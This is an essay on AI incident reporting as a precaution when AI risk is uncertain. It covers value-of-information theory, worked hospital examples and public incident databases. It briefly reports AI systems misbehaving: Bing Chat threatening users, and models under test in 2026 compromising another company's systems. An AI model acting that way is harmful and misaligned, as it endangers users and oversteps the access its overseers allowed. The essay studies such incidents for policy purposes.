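# Collecting data on AI harms as a precaution when the risk is uncertain

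## The argument for recording AI harms now

Incident reporting means sending an account of a harmful event or a near miss to a body that collects such accounts. Pilots, nurses, banks and factory operators have done this for decades, some by choice and some under a legal duty. Researchers and legislators have since proposed it for artificial intelligence (AI), and a few jurisdictions now require it of some AI developers. Its supporters disagree widely about how dangerous AI is, but they share the argument that recording the harms of present systems takes few resources and helps whatever the risk turns out to be, so it is a sensible precaution while the size of the risk is still unsettled.

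A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a loose stair carpet. If a tenant trips on the carpet but catches the handrail, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the next tenant falls and breaks a wrist, that is an incident, and the email telling the landlord about it is an incident report. Similarly, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Some writers use the word "incident" more broadly. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, also include events that could have caused harm, and legislators in the European Union, California and New York each define the term differently.

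*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes mandatory reporting by organisations, voluntary reporting by individuals and groups, and "citizen reporting" by journalists, watchdogs and the public. Dixon and Frase surveyed the field and found only two citizen-reporting organisations actively collecting AI incidents. Wei and Heim write that reports can help people improve systems so that past harms do not recur, identify new risks, check whether safeguards work, and estimate risks for insurance policies.

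### The premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Collecting reports of AI harms costs little or nothing.
2. The data help whether the risk from AI is small or large.
3. Nobody can recover later what nobody recorded at the time.
4. So even a person who doubts that AI is very dangerous should support collecting the data now.

The claim about recovery supplies the "now". Without it, a sceptic could accept the rest and still wait a few years.

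Estimates of the risk from AI differ so widely that the argument for collecting data on harms needs to hold whether the risk is high or low. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and specialists with opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12 percent. A policy that makes sense only near one of those figures will not persuade people who hold the other. A no-regret policy avoids this problem because it helps, or at least does no harm, whatever the risk turns out to be.

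For incident reporting to pass that test, the data must be worth collecting even if the sceptics are right and AI produces only ordinary harms. There is a fair case that they would be. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe a tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, information that would not yet exist when a prediction could help. Testing had missed this mistake, which emerged only when the tool was in use. Other hospitals would want to know about a failure like this.

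The same claim looks weaker once people start counting the reports. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that if reported AI harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more of the failures, detection may have improved, or use may have doubled. To tell these apart, an analyst needs to divide the count by a denominator, the amount of use. Regulators have one for automated vehicles, in miles driven, but not for most other uses. For example, nearly all the largest American companies run software that tracks and screens job applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes. People can still learn from a single well-described report, such as the sepsis case, without a denominator. The trend in reports is harder to interpret without one, and it is the evidence that people who disagree about the size of the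 risk would most like to see.

Data can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that record was one reason engineers neglected warnings about the tenth. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses this example to argue against waiting for proof of harm. Incident files can mislead in the same way. A file with few reports may mean that little went wrong, or that the capture rate, the share of events that end up in a report, is low. If readers mistake a low capture rate for a lack of harm, the file has itself done harm, and collecting the data was not quite a no-regret policy.

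Casper and colleagues illustrate the point about recovery with Bing Chat, a chatbot Microsoft announced in February 2023 that occasionally turned aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that had led to them. Casper and colleagues also explain that lawyers commonly advise engineers against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may obtain the document in a lawsuit. Companies have lost cases after their staff discussed risks in messages that a court could later see. Without a duty to document, a firm therefore has a motive to avoid creating such records.

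Some evidence of AI harms can still be recovered later without any reporting system, provided that it survives and someone has a reason to look. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing compromised the systems of another AI company. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, which nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Presumably they could do so because logs of the earlier runs still existed. But logs don't record why a team chose a certain design, or what happened to people who never learned that an AI system had handled their case.

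Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of AI catastrophe because there is no reference class for them, meaning a body of similar past events like the accident records insurers use to price car policies. They thereby give sceptics, perhaps unintentionally, the best reason to start recording harms now, because a record would in time provide a reference class for ordinary harms. Whether it would also help estimate the risk of catastrophe depends on whether small failures predict large ones, which safety engineers in other industries have long debated. Dixon and Frase add a practical reason to start early. In 2024 they saw a chance to set up a reporting framework while the stakes were still relatively low, and they thought that chance was shrinking as AI spread.

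### Support from opposed camps

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, and they oppose restrictions justified by speculative risks. They want policymakers to prefer measures that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They think early warning systems, legal protection for researchers, whistleblower protection and requirements for adverse event reporting (the medical name for incident reporting) would help whatever the future of AI. By contrast, they write that promoting competition through open release of models would help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They cautiously recommend it anyway but do not expect everyone to agree, whereas they hope for consensus on reporting.

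Some advocates of recording AI harms now are dissatisfied with existing records. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, takes its cases from news reports, so it reflects the selection and bias in news coverage. These advocates want more research on harms, as well as policies designed to produce evidence.

Casper and colleagues worry that demanding proof before regulating will leave serious risks unaddressed, as they say it did with tobacco and fossil fuels. Incident reporting is the last of the 15 regulatory objectives they list. They criticise, among others, Bommasani, Arora, Choi and colleagues, whose *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) calls for strong evidence before governments adopt what it calls highly committal policy. Bommasani and colleagues also want incident reporting and monitoring of harms after release. The two groups disagree about how firmly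 the state should require these measures, and Casper and colleagues object that the proposal assigns regulators no particular role.

Something similar has happened among politicians. Two Democratic members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, attended a January 2026 meeting on advanced AI where participants looked for "no-regrets" government actions, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026). In June Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* quotes a supporter who praised it for closing a gap "without dictating how companies innovate". Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) reports that by October a White House task force had said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer supports reporting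 because people will find AI harms easier to deal with if they all work from one factual record.

At an event in early 2024, five experts at RAND, an American policy research institute, discussed which AI policies reasonable people might agree on while disagreeing about existential risk, according to RAND's newsletter item *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024). The five were themselves divided on the risk. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reports that Jonathan Welburn and Nidhi Kalra did not think AI currently posed an irreversible threat, Benjamin Boudreaux and Jeff Alstott thought it did threaten humanity's future, and Edward Geist was unsure. All five supported independent, high-quality research to assess AI's risks and inform policy, and Boudreaux wanted that research to look at harms in context, in criminal justice, schools and employment. Such research needs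 data about what went wrong, which is a reason to record harms, but a person can favour the research and still oppose a legal duty to supply the data. Later work at RAND went further. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American experts, and disclosure programmes were among the near-term steps that came out of it.

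This agreement is good evidence that the idea does not depend on one estimate of the risk, but weaker evidence that the parties want the same system. Casper and colleagues have in mind substantial incidents at the developers of the most advanced models. Moran's bill covers dangerous capabilities and theft of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) as well as accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that hardly anyone knows how criminals and other hostile users actually use AI. Someone who would welcome a register of faulty hospital software might see a register of alarming laboratory results as a waste of effort, or as publicity for a theory they reject. The parties may stop agreeing when they have to draft a reporting threshold, the rule that sets which events people must or may report.

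### Process and substantive regulation

Casper and colleagues make the most careful case that uncertainty favours collecting data. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a required nutrition label is process regulation. A duty to report AI incidents is also process regulation, since it allows the product to stay on the market.

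They then argue that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule, because a mistaken ban forfeits real benefits. The same ignorance is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing knowledge. Their example is a requirement that developers register any system whose training exceeds a certain cost or amount of computing power. They admit that such thresholds are poor proxies for danger, and that the rule would sometimes impose unnecessary paperwork on firms that regulators never meant to cover. They call this downside "practically negligible" compared with the large-scale risks that researchers attribute to AI.

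The paperwork is negligible compared with a catastrophe only if the catastrophe is at all likely, which sceptics dispute. To persuade them, the argument must show that the paperwork is small compared with benefits they also believe in, such as fewer bad sepsis alerts. That may well be true, but the registration example does not establish it. Registration is also the easiest case, because a developer registers a model only once. For incident reporting, the developer has to repeatedly notice events, decide whether each one qualifies, find out what happened and write it up.

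Casper and colleagues respond to the objection that their list of requirements would burden developers. They accept that documentation is a burden, but argue that it is a far lighter one than substantive rules and that developers already plan to do much of the work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had publicly committed to even the heaviest items, such as risk assessments and staged release. This argument is persuasive for those three companies, but less so for a small firm that builds a product on someone else's model and has made no such commitments.

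The other objection is that information gathered under mild rules could lead to harsh ones, or to lawsuits. Proponents grant that regulation and liability do creep, but answer that if process rules led to substantive ones, it would be because the information had persuaded policymakers. This seems right as a point about democratic decision-making, but it assumes that the information is sound, and a count of harms without a denominator can mislead people. The answer also concedes that a reporting firm takes on a risk, since its report could lead to a justified lawsuit that may benefit society but costs the firm money.

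### Versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The strong version appears in a statement by scientists, lawyers and activists who met at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin in 1998. They held that people should take precautionary measures even where science has not fully established cause and effect, and that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. Applied to AI, the strong version would require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it, while the weak version would only rule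 out uncertainty about the danger as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

Critics of the strong version of the precautionary principle, including the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, usually object that precautions carry their own risks, so a rule against taking unproven risks would also forbid the precautions. For example, keeping a medical AI tool off the market may also lead to deaths. Few people reject the weak version, but it settles less than its supporters sometimes suppose. It requires "cost-effective" measures, and people still have to find out whether a given reporting scheme is cost-effective.

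In a later Knight Institute essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an intervention is more extraordinary, and needs a stronger justification, the more it restricts activity because of anticipated harms, limits the liberty of people not directly responsible for those harms, and bypasses the normal process of government. A licensing regime for AI models, imposed by emergency order, would score high on all three. A reporting duty passed by a legislature scores low. It stops no one from building or releasing anything, it mostly concerns events that have already happened, and if the legislature repeals it, no useful product will have been lost in the meantime. Few precautions are milder, though it does create work for companies whose models other people misuse.

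Narayanan and Kapoor class recording AI harms under resilience, the capacity of a system to take a shock and recover, and would not call it precaution. This helps explain how they can consistently favour reporting and oppose the precautionary principle for AI, since the precaution they object to is restriction.

### Low cost and no cost

The premise about cost is sometimes stated as "collection costs little" and sometimes as "collection costs nothing", and people often treat the two as the same. The second is much easier to refute, since one paid hour spent on a form disproves it. Proponents also acknowledge costs. Casper and colleagues mention the burden of documentation, and Bommasani and colleagues mention the potential overhead of disclosure. Kapoor and Narayanan write that resilience as a whole, of which reporting is one small part, "requires significant investment", though far less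 than trying to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. A careful defence of the argument doesn't require collection to be free. Decision theorists value information by how much it improves a decision, so a costly measure can still be worth it, and one that costs almost nothing can be a waste if no one uses the information.

The claim that recording harms costs little is harder to test, because the work is split among several people and filling in the form may be the smallest part of it. Someone has to detect the event, a lawyer may want to read the report before it is submitted, and an official has to read it afterwards. If the rules cover too many trivial events, the resulting over-reporting makes important reports harder to find, and officials may miss some of them.

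The burden of a reporting duty depends mostly on who has to report. Under Moran's bill, the Department of Commerce would designate the models whose capabilities pose significant risks. Only the developers of those models would have to report dangerous activity, within seven days of discovering it, and they could send fuller details later. A handful of wealthy companies might have to report a few times a year. Matias and Zhang think the need for reporting extends well beyond such companies. By early 2026, hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) were in circulation, and in June researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download and run could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Reports from the largest laboratories would miss most of that activity. To capture it, the duty would have to cover thousands of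 small developers and users, many of whom have no legal staff and no routine for detecting problems.

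## How much evidence is worth to a decision

Collecting reports from thousands of small developers would take a lot of work, and whether that work would be worthwhile depends on what people would do differently after reading the reports. Decision theorists call the expected improvement in a decision from new evidence the value of information. Their best-known result comes close to proving that people should always gather more evidence when doing so takes no money or effort.

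### Good's theorem

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, which proves that free evidence never lowers the expected value of an ideal reasoner's decision. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, credits the result to two earlier works, an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson that later writers neglected.

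The ideal reasoner gives a probability to each way the world might be and picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by those probabilities. When evidence comes in, the reasoner updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. The value of information is then:

Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ E[U(a) | e] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here *a* is an option, *e* is a possible result of the evidence, P(e) is the probability of that result, and E[U(a) | e] is the expected utility of the option given that result. The last term is the expected utility of choosing the best option before seeing the evidence. The sum before it is the expected utility of choosing the best option after seeing the evidence, averaged over all possible results.

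The expected value of evidence to a decision cannot be negative, because the reasoner can always ignore it. Suppose a hospital would buy a safeguard if it had no data. It can still buy the safeguard whatever the data show, so its best option after looking is at least as good as buying, judged by its updated probabilities. Those probabilities average out to the original ones, so the expected utility of buying, averaged over all possible results, is the same as before the hospital looked. Looking first therefore does at least as well as not looking. It does better if some possible result would change the hospital's mind, and if no result would, the evidence is worth nothing to that decision.

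True evidence can still lead someone to a worse outcome. In *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, Pettigrew (2024) imagines a person who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 in any weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so the person stays in. Then they learn, correctly, that it is not raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so they go out, find that it is windy, and end up with 6 instead of 8. Good's guarantee covers only the average, and on average finding out whether it is raining still helps, raising the expected value from 8 to about 9.3.

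### A worked example

Suppose the hospital uses an AI tool that may be dangerous. A dangerous tool would cause $100,000 of harm unless the hospital buys a $10,000 safeguard, which prevents the harm completely. Without further data, the hospital should buy the safeguard if it puts the chance of danger above 10 percent. It can also consult incident reports from other hospitals, which trigger an alarm with probability 0.8 if the tool is dangerous and 0.1 if it is safe.

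If the hospital initially puts the chance of danger at 5 percent and has no data, it goes without the safeguard and its expected loss is 5. With the data, it has a 13.5 percent chance of an alarm. An alarm would raise the chance of danger to about 30 percent, so the hospital would buy the safeguard, which adds 1.35 to its expected loss. There is also a 1 percent chance that the tool is dangerous and no alarm sounds, which adds another 1. The expected loss with data is 2.35 instead of 5, so the data are worth 2.65.

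| Chance of danger beforehand | After an alarm | After no alarm | Expected loss without data | Expected loss with data | Value of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.02% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% | 5 | 2.35 | 2.65 |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% | 10 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% | 10 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 89% | 18% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the chance of danger beforehand is 0.1 percent, an alarm makes danger about eight times as likely, but that is still too unlikely to justify buying the safeguard. If the chance is 50 percent, the hospital will buy the safeguard even when no alarm sounds, because danger is still 18 percent likely, and an 18 percent chance of losing 100 is worse than a certain loss of 10. The data have value only when the chance beforehand is between about 1.4 percent and 33 percent. They are worth most at 10 percent, where the hospital would have no reason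 to prefer either option without them.

So the premise that data help whether the risk is small or large fails for a single decision. A hospital that is confident enough either way would act the same with or without the reports. It might still end up with better beliefs. Pettigrew describes a companion theorem, proved by Graham Oddie in 1997, that gathering evidence never makes a person's beliefs less accurate in expectation. But a hospital director would have trouble justifying the staff time on those grounds.

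### One record, many decisions

A defender of data collection can reply that people collect incident reports to inform more than one decision. The same reports may help a hospital choose a safeguard, an insurer set a premium and a regulator decide whether to order a recall, and each has a different amount at stake.

The range in which data are useful depends on the stakes. If the chance of danger stays at 0.1 percent but a large hospital network would lose 2,000 instead of 100, the safeguard is worth its cost once the chance of danger reaches 0.5 percent. An alarm is enough to raise the chance that far, and the data are worth about 0.6. Now suppose the chance of danger is 50 percent, there is no cheap safeguard, and the only remedy is to withdraw the tool at a cost of 50. An alarm is then a reason to withdraw the tool and silence is a reason to keep it, so the data are worth 17.5. A sceptic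 and a pessimist can therefore both use the same data, although for different decisions.

The value of the reports also adds up across everyone who uses them, and they only have to be collected once. If ten hospitals use the same tool and each thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is dangerous, the reports are worth 26.5 in total, though each hospital still has to spend time reading them. "The risk from AI" covers many separate probabilities. Someone who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is close to zero may well think there is a 10 percent chance that a particular sepsis alert is faulty.

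Usually nobody knows in advance which decisions the data will serve. Pettigrew shows that Good's theorem still holds then, as long as the reasoner also learns from the fact that a particular decision has come up. If the reasoner doesn't, even free data can lead to worse decisions. In Pettigrew's example, a bet wins in one of three possible situations and loses in the other two, but the person is offered it only in one of the losing situations. Data that rule out the other losing situation make the bet look attractive to anyone who doesn't realize that being offered it means it will lose. A regulator who considers a recall only after serious complaints could make a similar mistake by relying on the average incident rate across the whole file, which would understate the risk from the products that draw such complaints.

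This reply supports a weaker premise than the original. A record of AI harms is likely to help someone with some decision at almost any level of risk, but only if such decisions come up and the people making them consult the record.

### Costs, concealment and misreading

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the faulty assumptions behind it. Nobody has found a mistake in the algebra, but the proof requires conditions that real reporting systems seldom meet. The most obvious is that the evidence must be free.

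Pettigrew subtracts the cost of evidence from its value. If the hospital's share of the reporting system costs 1, the data are worth having only when the chance of danger is between about 2.7 and 30 percent. If it costs more than 6.3, they are never worth having for this decision. Reporting also takes staff time that could have gone to testing the tool, which might have taught them more.

Hosiasson proved that if two sources of evidence cost the same and one contains all the information in the other and more, the fuller source is never the worse choice. This does not by itself justify reporting everything, because wider reporting rules cost more and the proof concerns an ideal reasoner, who can read a million reports without missing any. Real officials cannot, as economists found when they modelled over-reporting by banks.

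The proof also requires that collecting evidence does not change the world. People who know they are being watched may behave differently or disclose less. A firm that must report its accidents may take more care to avoid them, which is a benefit the formula leaves out. But the firm may also stop writing things down, as the lawyers described by Casper and colleagues advise.

Suppose concealment halves the chance that a dangerous tool triggers an alarm, from 0.8 to 0.4. At a 10 percent chance of danger, the value of the data drops from 6.3 to 2.7. The data are also useful over a narrower range, when the chance of danger is between 2.7 and 14 percent. If concealment makes dangerous tools trigger alarms no more often than safe ones, the data have no value.

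A reporting system could be worse than none if engineers who avoid leaving a paper trail also stop investigating faults, because the tools then become more dangerous. A hospital with no data and a 5 percent chance that its tool is dangerous has an expected loss of 5. With the reliable alarm, the chance of danger would have to rise to about 15 percent before the hospital was worse off than with no reporting system. With the weakened alarm, a rise to just over 6 percent would be enough. A reporting system can therefore still help despite some concealment or some loss of care, but when both occur, even a small increase in danger can make it worse than having none.

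Readers can also misread the data. Good's proof assumes that the reasoner knows how reliable the evidence is, which in the example means knowing that a dangerous tool triggers an alarm 80 percent of the time. Suppose a hospital believes this, but the true figure is 40 percent because most incidents go unreported. It starts with a 20 percent chance of danger, so without data it would have bought the safeguard and lost 10. If it sees no alarm, it concludes that the chance of danger has fallen to about 5 percent, when it is really 14 percent, and doesn't buy the safeguard. A hospital that buys the safeguard only after an alarm loses 13.6 on average, which is 3.6 more than it would have lost without the free data. If it had been right about the alarm, the data would have reduced its average loss by 3.6.

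A hospital that knew how low the capture rate was would have bought the safeguard anyway, and the data would not have harmed the hospital.

Even true reports can be misread. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a handkerchief is rose, teal or ochre with equal probability. Its owner will say "rose or teal" if it is either of those, and "teal or ochre" if it is ochre. You can then take a bet that wins 3 if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before hearing the owner, you should refuse, because the bet loses a third of a unit on average. After either statement, teal seems to have an even chance, so you always accept the bet you should have refused.

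Your mistake is to consider what the owner says but not how the owner chooses what to say. Someone who knew the rule would know that "teal or ochre" always means ochre, and would profit from the conversation. Readers of incident reports have the same problem when a company describes its failures accurately but chooses which ones to describe.

By contrast, the theorem can still hold when reports are merely doubtful. A developer may dispute that its system caused an accident, and the facts may never become clear. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's result to people who update on uncertain information by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule, under which a report can shift a probability without making anything certain. For them, free information still never has a negative expected value. So a public body does not have to settle who was to blame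 before it files a report, provided readers give the report only as much weight as it deserves.

### Data collection as a reason to delay

A more political objection is that collecting evidence becomes an excuse for doing nothing. Good's proof compares making the same decision with and without the data, and it assumes that nothing is lost by waiting. If a harmful product stays in use while officials study it, the harm done in the meantime must be subtracted from the value of the data. In the worked example, at a 10 percent chance of danger, a delay that added more than 6.3 to the expected harm would outweigh the value of the data.

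An AI company that wants to avoid regulation could support an incident database and then ask everyone to wait for the results. Tobacco is the standard precedent. In January 1954 American cigarette companies placed newspaper advertisements saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and promised to fund research. Congress did not require a health warning on packets until 1965. Similarly, in March 2001 President George W. Bush cited incomplete scientific knowledge when he opposed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions, and in June he announced a research initiative.

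But these precedents are weaker evidence against data collection than they seem. The cigarette companies offered research as a substitute for action, but they eventually lost because of data from studies that followed smokers and counted the deaths. They also hid their own damaging findings from the public, so a duty to disclose would probably have shortened the delay. A government can also act while it collects data, by requiring a safeguard now and using later reports to decide whether to keep it. This works best when the safeguard is easy to reverse, such as an extra check on a hospital tool.

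A government can also decide in advance what it will do when the data reach a certain level. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose this for AI systems that carry out AI research. They want the government to specify thresholds at which such automation is likely to pose severe risks, and to give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work once a threshold is passed. They are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they look for low-regret measures, including greater transparency.

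Their thresholds concern capabilities, but the same idea applies to incident counts. If a regulator has announced that ten confirmed injuries will trigger a review, a company cannot easily argue after the tenth that more study is needed. But the regulator would have to choose the number carefully if it has no denominator, such as the number of users.

The objection still has some force, because a legislature with limited time may pass a reporting law, feel that it has dealt with AI, and move on. Value-of-information calculations cannot estimate how likely that is.

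### Imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk

This assumes that a person can put a single probability on the danger. Many people who think about AI say they cannot, and some philosophers hold that a range of probabilities is the rational response to thin evidence. For people who reason with ranges, Good's theorem can fail even when the evidence is free and they understand it perfectly. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld examined failures of this kind in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008).

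Pettigrew explains how this happens using an urn devised by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961. It contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You can choose between two bets on the next ball drawn. One pays £1 million if the ball is red or yellow, the other if it is black or yellow. The black-or-yellow bet has exactly a two-thirds chance of winning, while the chance for the red-or-yellow bet could be anything from one third to one. One cautious rule for reasoning with ranges is to judge each bet by the lowest chance it might have. If you follow that rule, you will take the black-or-yellow bet.

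Now suppose that someone offers to tell you, before you choose, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it is not, you would switch to the red-or-yellow bet, because at least a third of the remaining balls must be red, while there may be no black balls at all. If you accept the offer, you will therefore win on red or yellow and lose on black, so the chance of winning you can be sure of falls from two thirds to one third. Because you can foresee this, you would pay not to be told.

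Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, discuss a related effect called dilation, in which new information widens a person's range of probabilities. Philosophers disagree about what to conclude. *Can free evidence be bad?*, by Bradley and Steele, confirms that Good's theorem does not carry over to the plausible decision theories for imprecise beliefs, but treats this as a puzzle, because it also seems irrational to pay to avoid free evidence. Whether the information does harm depends largely on how a person handles a series of decisions. If you could commit to the black-or-yellow bet whatever you heard, the information would do you no harm. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, also offers some reassurance by showing that rational people with imprecise probabilities still defer to their better-informed selves.

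Lara Buchak described another exception in 2010, for people who have precise probabilities but dislike risk more than ordinary expected utility theory allows. A common version of Buchak's theory gives bad outcomes extra importance. A person starts from the worst possible outcome and weights each improvement on it by the square of the chance of doing at least that well.

Suppose the hospital reasons like this and starts with an 18 percent chance of danger. Without data, it buys the safeguard, for a certain loss of 10. With data, it would buy the safeguard after an alarm but go without if there was none, because it would then count going without as a loss of only 9.1. Before the hospital sees the data, however, this plan carries a 3.6 percent chance that the tool is dangerous, no alarm sounds, and the hospital loses the full 100. The plan's average loss is only 5.9, but with Buchak's weighting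 the hospital counts it as 10.9. That is worse than the certain 10, so the hospital would rather not see the reports. *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* argues further that if this attitude to risk is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even when the aim is to have accurate beliefs.

These exceptions show that more information is not always better. As objections to recording AI harms, though, they seem much less serious than the risk of misreading the evidence. They arise when a single decision-maker expects to react to the evidence in a way it would now prefer to rule out, and fixing a rule in advance solves this. A public record also has many readers, and a cautious hospital's reason for not looking at it is hardly a reason for an insurer or a manufacturer to go without it.

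### Break-even analysis

People who cannot agree on the probability of harm, or who refuse to name one, can instead work out how likely harm would have to be for a measure to be worth its cost. Then they only need to judge whether the real probability is above or below that threshold. In the worked example, the threshold is 10 percent, so the hospital can decide to buy the safeguard without knowing whether the chance of danger is 15 or 40 percent.

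RAND applied this method to AI research in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*. According to a summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), the report uses a break-even analysis to examine whether such an investment could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. In another report, from October 2025, RAND researchers considered what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs.

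The usual method starts with an estimate of the risk and calculates how much spending it justifies. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones uses the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. Jones estimates that if the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5 percent of national output a year on reducing it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. A reader who accepts this reasoning but thinks the risk is a thousandth of that size can still reject the conclusion, because avoiding the smaller risk is worth only $100 per person.

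Break-even analysis uses the same price for a life but leaves the probability unspecified. A measure that costs one dollar per person breaks even if it reduces each person's chance of dying by one in ten million. A national reporting system for AI incidents that cost $20 million a year would break even if it prevented two deaths a year, or an equivalent amount of injury and financial loss. If one report in a hundred led to a change that saved a life, 200 reports a year would be enough. These figures are invented, but the method replaces a dispute about the future of AI with questions people can check against experience, such as how many reports arrive and how often they lead to repairs.

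The method resolves only some disagreements. A measure that breaks even at a 5 percent risk of catastrophe would still divide the worried and sceptical forecasters in the study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. One that breaks even at 0.01 percent, below even the sceptics' estimate, should satisfy both groups if they agree on how much it would reduce the risk. For faulty hospital software, a few years of reports could show whether the benefits exceed the break-even point. There is no such record for catastrophes, and years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about how likely one is.

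## Public databases of AI incidents and what they count

Since 2018 a small group of researchers has collected accounts of AI failures, mostly from the news, in the public AI Incident Database. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches the world's news automatically. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, also covers disputes about algorithms and automation. AI companies have no duty to contribute to any of them. The collections therefore show roughly how much people can learn about AI harms from public sources alone, with little burden on the industry.

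### How the AI Incident Database works

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, launched the AI Incident Database, modelling it on transport accident records and a cybersecurity programme that gives each reported software vulnerability a standard number. Anyone can submit a report through the website, and people are encouraged to do so even if they are unsure whether an event qualifies. Companies seldom report their own failures, partly because an opponent could use the report against them in court.

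In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) thank 96 named submitters, but the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, has contributed roughly half of the database's incidents. The website credits him with 902 new incidents, and anonymous contributors, who come next, with 156. In September 2026 the newest entry on the home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was number 1697. The website's staff list includes only two incident editors, Atherton and McGregor.

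The editors distinguish reports from incidents. A report is a single source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. An incident is the editors' own summary of one event, with its own number. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, a local newspaper covers it and a regulator later investigates, the database should contain several reports but only one incident. If the editors did not group reports by incident, a widely covered event would look like dozens of failures. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025, or more than four reports per incident.

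*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) limits inclusion to specific events that caused or nearly caused harm and probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A near miss qualifies only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near miss, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually doesn't. A chatbot outage that affects thousands of users does not qualify unless it has serious consequences, such as interrupting emergency care.

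The test of whether AI made a difference can be hard to apply. In September 2026 the editors added the case of a student who reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack in Zürich that seriously injured three five-year-old boys. They also added the cases of two American police officers who had used a system that reads number plates to track women they knew. A stricter editor could have left out all three cases. The student might have carried out much the same attack without a chatbot, and one of the officers had also used other police databases.

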